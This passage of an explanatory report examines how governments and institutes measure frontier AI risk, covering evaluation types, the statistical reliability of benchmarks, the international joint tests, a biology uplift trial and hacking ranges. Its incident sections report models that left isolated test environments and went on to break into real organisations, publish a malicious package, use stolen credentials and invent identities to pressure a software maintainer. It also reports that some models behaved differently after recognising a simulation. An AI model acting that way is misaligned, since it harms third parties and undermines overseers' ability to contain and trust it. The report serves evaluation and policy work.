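# How governments judge whether AI risk can be measured

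## What governments want to measure, and who measures it

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI, or make agreements with one another about it, need a way to tell how dangerous a given system is. Since 2023 several have set up technical bodies to do this, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These bodies mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. The tests produce figures such as the share of hacking challenges a model solved or the number of biology questions it got right. Most of these figures measure what a model can do rather than the risk it poses.

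### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it well and gives it suitable tools. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, usually over some period, so its natural units are ones such as deaths or dollars per year.

Testers can measure a model's ability to find software flaws fairly directly, for example by giving it a hundred programs with known flaws and counting how many it finds. Software companies would pay for this skill, but criminals can also use it to break into systems whose owners have not yet repaired the flaws. How much harm follows depends largely on people and circumstances outside the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit SaferAI, splits the question into four quantities: how many attackers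 there are, how many attacks each one attempts in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. In the simplest case, multiplying the four gives the expected yearly damage.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 break-ins a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss from those 1,000 attempts is $20 million a year. Then the groups get the model. Ten more groups enter the business because it has become easier, every group makes 30 attempts a year, and the success rate rises to 3%. Now 54 of 1,800 attempts succeed and the expected loss is $54 million a year, $34 million more than before. But if software companies had the same model some months earlier and fixed most of the flaws it can find, perhaps only 1% of those 1,800 attempts would succeed. The expected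 loss would then be $18 million, less than before the model existed, even though the model's score on the hundred programs would be the same in both cases.

Most published figures measure what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. Murray and colleagues point out that these are levels of capability, which is "only the source of risk". They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. That rule limits the probability of a harm, which the AI frameworks do not do.

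A few researchers try to estimate real-world harm from test scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, built by the SaferAI team. The team asked human experts, and language models standing in for experts, to use scores on two hacking benchmarks to estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. These estimates rest heavily on judgement because there is still little data on actual harm that anyone can trace to AI.

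### Types of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system that yields a score or a finding. Five types are common:

- An automated test, or benchmark, puts a fixed set of questions or tasks to the model, and software marks the answers.
- An agent test gives the model tools and a goal and lets it work alone over many steps, for example to break into a simulated computer network.
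- In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous help or for ways around its safeguards.
- An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it.
- A propensity test looks at what a model tends to do when it has a choice, where the other types mostly look at what it can do or help people do.

The tests that are easiest to run give weaker evidence. Automated tests are quick but often miss part of what a model can do, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of company practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. Red-teaming and uplift studies take more time and need human experts, but they bear more directly on harm. In the example of the software flaws, a benchmark or an agent test would measure the skill itself, while an uplift study with would-be attackers could give some evidence of the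 rise in the success rate from 2% to 3%. No test of a model can measure how many criminal groups there are or how much the damage would cost.

Evaluators who test a model's capabilities also have to decide how hard to try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. A model may score badly because it lacks the skill, because the prompt was poor, or because it refused. In hacking tests, elicitation often means switching off the filters that stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help.

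### The bodies that measure

The companies that build the models also test them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their teams tend to start by comparing a new model with an older one that the company already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, the team can stop there. This rarely helps with a frontier model, which by definition tends to outscore its predecessors. The team then checks whether the model lacks a skill that an attacker would need, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. If it finds no missing skill, it may simulate large parts of an attack from end to end, with and without the model. Companies also bring in outside evaluators. Irregular builds hacking exercises for Anthropic, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has signed an agreement to investigate incidents in Anthropic's tests.

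Britain's body for measuring AI risk is AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Companies let it test their models with the usual filters turned off.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026, NIST's official description of it was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most of its published work still carries the name CAISI. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its mandate also includes representing the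 United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

The centre is also small, and its position is unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Two former officials told the reporter anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt cannot have been complete or lasting, since NIST lists a draft guide from the centre on evaluating uplift, under the newest name, with comments open until 22 February 2027. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre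 in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Unlike both, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, under which some duties apply once a model reaches a legal threshold, such as a given amount of training compute.

These governments meet in an international network that dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, after which it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement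 and evaluations driven forward*, officials said the change reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. AISI saw the change as a sign of a shared commitment to rigorous methods. The UK government did not explain why the network dropped the word "safety". Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the change as one of a series. The British and American institutes had both dropped the word earlier in 2025.

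Britain and the United States, the network's most prominent members, give different reasons for taking part. British ministers cite public trust, which they expect to speed the adoption of AI. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American officials wrote that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This difference has not stopped technical work. By July 2026 the network had completed its first best-practice document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the members have yet to agree on the distinction between capability and risk. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, written after San Diego, lists as an open question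 whether evaluations should use risk models at all, meaning explicit accounts of how the system being tested could lead to harm.

### The Seoul statement and the incidents of 2026

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 states and the European Union signed a statement in which they planned to identify thresholds at which the level of risk from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations" (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They named two dangers in particular: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". At the same summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU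 said they aimed to form the network.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the ministers' agreement as the first to develop shared risk thresholds. That is accurate if "develop" is read strictly, because the ministers set no number and took on no legal duty. They also moved between risk and capability, which are often confused in this field. They defined the thresholds as levels of risk, and listed safeguards, likely misuse and a system's reach among the factors that might count. But when they described how to assess risk, they wrote of "defining and measuring model or system capabilities". China took part in the summit's discussions but is not among the signatories, so the plan for common thresholds began without the country where the American developers' main rivals are based.

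Two years later, the tests themselves led to break-ins. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and had reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise a model named Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen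 real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

In July Anthropic judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. It withdrew that judgement in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed and re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 hardly changed its actions when the researchers gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real, and it stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic described the behaviour as misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intend, and singled out biased reasoning and recklessness. It also acknowledged that its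 checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

The researchers then built simulated versions of the incidents, which are a good example of a propensity test. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about the real world from the 30% figure.

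A government institute, AISI, had a similar experience in the same weeks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and run them without their developers' filters, because it wanted to see the most they could do. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

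These counts do not give a reliable rate, because the runs were not independent. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs and took part in 43 overall, or about one in five. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI states that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The episode is also awkward for governments because the testers were measuring a capability and encountered a propensity, which a score for hacking skill does not capture. They had removed the model's usual safeguards to measure the capability fully.

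Anyone who asks a government to act on figures like these has to answer three questions. The first is whether the measurement is good enough. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The second is who will believe the measurement, given that the company that built a model usually has the best access to it and can change its interpretation of an incident within weeks. The third is whether anyone else can check the measurement. Anthropic now supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", and such an agreement would require states to test one another's figures rather than take them on trust.

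## Reliability: whether repeated tests agree

A regulator can make little use of a score that changes every time the test is run. Reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree, has two parts. Repeatability is agreement when the same team repeats a test with the same set-up, and reproducibility is agreement when another team runs the test with its own code and equipment. An institute that wants to know whether this year's model is better at hacking than last year's mostly needs repeatability, because it can test both models itself. Resolving a company's dispute over a result, or comparing two governments' figures, also requires reproducibility.

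### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it picks each one partly at random. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Even at temperature zero, answers vary somewhat, for instance because the company hosting the model processes requests in batches, according to *Best Practice*, guidance that the governments' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026.

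More conditions can change when a second team runs the test. The team may word the prompt differently, give the model other tools, or set a lower token limit, which reduces how long the model can work on a task. It may rent the model from another host, which may run a compressed, less capable version. It may also put more work into elicitation, and a team that spends a week improving its prompts will often get a higher score than one that spends an afternoon. Many tests also use a second language model to grade the answers, and that model makes mistakes.

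Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't remove an error that consistently skews the score in one direction. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, an automated grader passes 15 that human experts would fail and fails 5 that they would pass. The reported pass rate is then 10 percentage points too high. Grading 10,000 answers would shrink the statistical margin of error, but the pass rate would still be about 10 points too high.

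### How much a score can settle

A law might place duties on any model that can solve more than 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. If a model solves 30 of 50 test tasks, its measured success rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 46% to 74%. (If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true success rate.) The 50% threshold falls inside this interval, so the test does not establish whether the law applies. If the model kept solving 60% of the tasks, testers would need about 93 tasks in total for the whole interval to be above 50%.

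This calculation assumes the tasks are independent, but often they are not. A benchmark's writer may take five tasks from the same piece of software, and a model that works well with that software may solve all five. If the 50 tasks come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, the effective number of tasks is 50 divided by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which is about 17. The interval widens to roughly 36% to 84%, and the testers need about 280 tasks instead of 93.

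AI 800-3, a statistical report that NIST's *New Report* introduced in February 2026, distinguishes two measures that evaluators tend to mix up. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same 50 tasks a hundred times would pin down benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but generalized accuracy would remain uncertain because the testers would still have seen only 50 tasks. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A law about hacking ability is presumably concerned with generalized accuracy.

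NIST proposes a method, already common in other fields, that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, it usually gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. The models tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, while their answers to a given argument question were more likely to vary between attempts. A single run is therefore a worse guide to how well a model spots invalid arguments than to how well it reads tables.

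### Proving that something almost never happens

Some of the failures that worry governments would be intolerable even if very rare, and showing that a failure is that rare takes many test runs. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, testers can therefore conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 runs without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 474,000 runs in total.

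Few AI tests have been close to that size. Even Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs would have supported a bound of only about 1 in 47,000 if it had found no break-ins and the runs had been independent. The rule of three also holds only if testers notice every failure. That is a strong assumption when the evidence is a hundred thousand long transcripts, too many for people to read, so that an AI model has to review them.

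### The joint testing exercises

The international network has run three exercises in which several governments tested the same models. The aim was to improve methods, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) states that ranking models was not the main focus.

| Exercise | Participants | Models tested | Tests |
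|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics and reading comprehension; the US team also ran a test in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts |
| July 2025 | The same nine | Two models on fraud and data leakage, two on hacking | 156 fraud and leakage tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

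The first exercise is the cleanest test of reproducibility. Three national teams gave the same openly available model a set of word problems for schoolchildren. All three used eight worked examples in the prompt, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the Singaporean team first recorded a score of 89.9%, against 96.4% for the Americans. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports a corrected Singaporean score of 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%, still 1.6 points below the American one. The stated margins, 0.6 points for the British and 0.5 for the Americans, are too small to account for that difference.

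On the reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving the prompt, and got 82.7. The British and American teams each reported a margin of error of 0.4 points or less, but their scores differed by 9.4 points. The margins cover how much a score would change if the same team repeated the same test. They don't include the effect of a different team writing the prompt, which was more than twenty times as large. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the model would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the British one.

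The later exercises found much disagreement about grading. In February 2025 the members tested whether two models would refuse harmful requests, and had both people and a third language model grade the responses. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the automated grader disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information, and the grader had accepted the response because of the warning. Some human annotators also changed their minds when they saw the same prompt a second time. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia ran independent tests, in one language each. The published results come from single runs, after a few repetitions in English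 and Japanese had looked consistent enough.

Grading got harder in July 2025, when the members moved on to agent tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as finding a fake passport or posting a file that happens to contain a password. Depending on the language, one automated grader disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans, so no single correction would work for every language. The two tested models handled the tasks safely about 46% and 23% of the time on average. Each single-language figure comes from one run of 156 tasks, and that sample size alone gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The report also gives two figures for the first model's English score, 57.1%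 in its Canadian section and 60% in its French section.

For the hacking tasks, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two models ten attempts at each task and then changed one setting at a time. On Intercode, the easier of the two benchmarks, one model had mixed results on 49% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. For the second model, the share was 57%. The scoring rule therefore matters a great deal. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A tester can honestly report either number, but 97% is closer to the success rate of an attacker who can keep trying, provided that a failed attempt takes few resources and nobody notices it.

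Some settings mattered less than the teams expected. Changing the prompt had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and neither did removing a single tool, because the models found workarounds. Without the tool for running Python programs, they ran Python from the command line, although one model used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode, a hacking benchmark. Raising the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, but Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models might make better use of the higher limit. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. The stronger model solved about two thirds of the Intercode tasks and about a tenth of those in Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges.

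Faults in the test environment also lowered scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the models had to open, which caused four failures in ten attempts. The write-up's results section reports that Model E loses accuracy as the temperature rises and Model F hardly changes, but its list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models, so anyone who chose settings from that list would have adjusted the wrong one.

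All these models are more than a year behind the frontier, so the size of the disagreements may differ for current models. But the causes are mostly ordinary features of testing, such as prompts, parsers and broken files, and using a more capable model does not remove them. The longer an agent works, the more chances these problems have to affect the result.

### What governments now prescribe

The network's guidance of July 2026 responds fairly directly to this experience. It is advice, not law, from technical bodies to third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. Evaluators should first write down why they are testing, then define the "construct", the specific ability they want to measure, and check that the chosen test measures it. They should then set out the protocol, the full set of procedures for choosing tasks, wording prompts, running the model and scoring its answers.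 They should use the same scoring rules for every model, but may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know its best performance, since a prompt that suits one model can hide the ability of another.

Elicitation gets the most detailed treatment. If evaluators adjust their prompts until the score on a set of tasks stops rising, part of the gain will come from quirks of those tasks, and the score will be too high. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for early exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts, and 20% to 30% that nobody looks at until the final measurement. This is sound practice, but it leaves small tests with few tasks for the final score. Of the 50 tasks in the example above, at most 15 would remain. A model that solved 9 of those 15 would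 again score 60%, with an interval from about 35% to 85%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and points out that the absolute number of tasks matters more. Many hacking benchmarks have too few tasks to follow these percentages and still leave enough for the final measurement.

Evaluators should also run several trials per task, report the uncertainty, check automated graders against human judgements on a sample, and keep full logs with the exact model version and settings. In the last stage, debugging, they should read transcripts, look for models that cheat (by searching for the answers online, for example), and compare early results with the developer's published scores to catch a badly configured model. But a team that looks for bugs only when its score differs from the developer's will find the errors that cause the difference and miss those it shares with the developer,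 so the two scores will agree more closely than they should.

The guidance leaves out much of what matters most for severe risks, including how to interpret results and build new tests, as well as red-teaming, propensity tests and uplift studies. It also leaves out agent tests, though the network thinks many of its practices also apply to them. Governments have thus agreed in some detail on how to run the easiest tests, but not yet on what a regulator may conclude from the scores.

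American guidance covers some of the same topics. In January 2026 NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, and took comments until the end of March. The network's document builds on AI 800-2 and still cites the draft. Unlike the network, NIST includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST wrote its voluntary practices mainly for technical staff, but expects them to be useful to buyers of AI systems too. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers uplift studies, one of the subjects the network had set aside.

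Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticizes AI 800-2 mainly for treating repeated runs as an option to weigh against cost rather than as a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while the models' consistency, robustness and ability to predict their own failures improved only marginally overall. They call these properties the reliability of the agent. This differs from the reliability of a test, though an erratic agent makes any single test of it less reliable. If a model always fails on the same tasks, its developer can work on those tasks or keep the model away from them, but nobody can plan around a model with the same accuracy that fails on different tasks each time.

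Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST, a US agency, will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them, and using a single laboratory for every test removes differences between teams. However, outsiders cannot reproduce the result without access to the data.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and validity, according to the network's guidance. Judging by the joint exercises, developers will find reproducibility hard to demonstrate.

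### Which rules these scores can support

Repeated tests now agree well enough to support a rule that triggers further scrutiny. Suppose a regulator is worried about models that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and orders a closer examination of any model that solves at least 18 out of 50. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve fewer than 18 less than 2% of the time, if the tasks were independent and the testers had elicited its full ability. Some harmless models would be examined unnecessarily, but that is a minor drawback. The scores can also support a duty to report results, and they can be used to compare successive models when one institute tests them in the same way and the differences are large.

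Test scores cannot yet support a ban, a fine or the refusal of a licence when the decision depends on a few percentage points. The pilot teams' results differed by more than nine points on a simple reading test, and nobody has published a comparable figure for frontier agents. Legislators could reduce these differences by specifying the tasks, prompts, number of attempts, token limit and grader in the rule itself. But prompts written for today's models may underestimate next year's, and underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. It might be better to have several competent teams run the test and use the highest score that passes a check for cheating, leaked answers and grading errors. Most of the faults in the joint hacking exercise lowered the scores, and a model rarely breaks into a well-built test system by luck.

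A rule also has to state who has the burden of proof when a result is uncertain. For the model that solved 30 tasks out of 50, the interval runs from 46% to 74%, so a regulator could not prove that the true rate is above 50%, and a developer could not prove that it is below 50%. The duty would therefore apply only if the burden of proof were on the developer.

Benchmarks of the present size are least useful for showing that a model will almost never do something terrible. A government that wanted assurance at the level of 1 in 100,000 would need hundreds of thousands of independent runs under realistic conditions, or another kind of evidence, such as proof that the model cannot access the systems it could damage. International limits face a further difficulty, because the pilot teams closed most of their gap on the mathematics test by sharing code and transcripts, which rival states may be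 unwilling to do.

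## Validity: whether a test result predicts harm outside the test

Suppose three laboratories give a model the same 100 multiple-choice questions about growing human cells, and the model scores 92 each time. The test is repeatable, but the score may still mislead a regulator. If the questions have been on the internet for years, the model may have memorised the answers in training and might do much worse on new questions about the same subject. The test would then lack construct validity, because it would measure memory of particular questions instead of the intended construct, knowledge of cell culture. Alternatively, the model may know the subject well, but beginners who follow its advice may still contaminate their dishes because they have never practised working cleanly. The test would then lack external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. A test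 can have both faults, and repeating it would not reveal either.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter asks for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is correct for the test's own setting, undistorted by leaked answers, broken tools or careless grading. A test can meet that standard and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a company could run a well-designed quiz on facts about viruses and present it as a test of whether a model helps people make one. External validity is the hardest of the three to demonstrate because the evidence has to come from outside the test.

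### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Frontier models outscore experts on several biology benchmarks, and governments worry that such models could help a novice make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benchmark results carry over to a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

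The participants worked through five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus used in research to carry genes into cells. They got safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

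Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five people in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but it did not rule out a large one. A ratio of 2.62 would mean a success rate of about 17% with AI, compared with 6.6% without it. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1, which also lies inside the interval. Too few people completed the tasks for a precise comparison. The researchers later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

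The result is more informative about how hard the work was. Four of the 77 beginners with AI completed it, so the true completion rate for such beginners was probably between 2% and 13%. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. Their forecast for the AI group was far too high, which is a reason to be careful with expert estimates of what a high biology score means in practice.

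Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%, but excluding dropouts can upset the balance that random assignment creates. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the rate without AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main outcome.

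Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models helped participants less in the laboratory than their benchmark scores had implied. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice that an answer is wrong. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

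Some of these obstacles will last longer than others. Wrong sequences are model errors, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology already make fewer of them. Handling cells cleanly depends on the user's skill, which better text answers may improve more slowly. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, but a determined group could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

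A null result with models from mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Even during the trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and the participants received access to both. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial does show that a model can score very well on biology questions and still give beginners little measurable help. To find out whether this is still true, someone would have to repeat the trial with current models, and with more people or easier tasks so that more participants finish.

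### The UK institute's hardest simulated network

Tests of hacking can come closer to reality, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. AISI builds such networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model attack them without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had built a route through it for the models to find.

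AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

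Statistical error is a minor concern here, since 12 successes in 12 independent runs put the true success rate above about 78%. But that rate applies to Zero Energy, where conditions differed from those a real attacker would face. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits AISI stated in its technical report. The table adds which way each one probably shifts the result.

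| Condition in the test | Situation outside it | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards | The public versions refuse or limit some help with hacking | Too high for an ordinary user |
| Automated protection, but no person or AI responding to alarms | Well-defended organisations have staff who respond | Too high for well-defended targets |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | An outsider first has to gain that access | Too high for an attack from outside |
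| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Most company networks are larger and rely on the cloud | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
| Limited budget and no human guidance | Attackers can spend more and steer the model | Too low for a skilled attacker |

The router error also matters for construct validity. AISI had meant to test whether a model could start outside the protected network, break in and then take it over. The models still had no login credentials, but they effectively began as intruders who already had a foothold. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately, so that the results will show a failure to break in even if the model is skilled at moving around inside.

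AISI judged that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems. It also gives the rating to a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy bears mainly on this second condition, and AISI's conclusion depends on whether a network without active defenders counts as hardened, which OpenAI's definition leaves open to argument.

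One way to check construct validity is to compare two tests that are supposed to measure the same ability. Irregular, which builds hacking exercises, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15%, 17% and none. The newer model scored well above the older one on both tests, which supports the claim that hacking ability has risen sharply. But the tests give different results on how close GPT-6 Astra is to the limit, because it succeeded in every completed run of one test and solved nothing in the top tier of the other. It also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

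### Finding flaws and exploiting them

"Hacking ability" is a loose construct. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them, which means working out how to use a flaw to make the software do something its owner would not allow. An attacker needs both skills. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately and found good evidence of a leap in only one.

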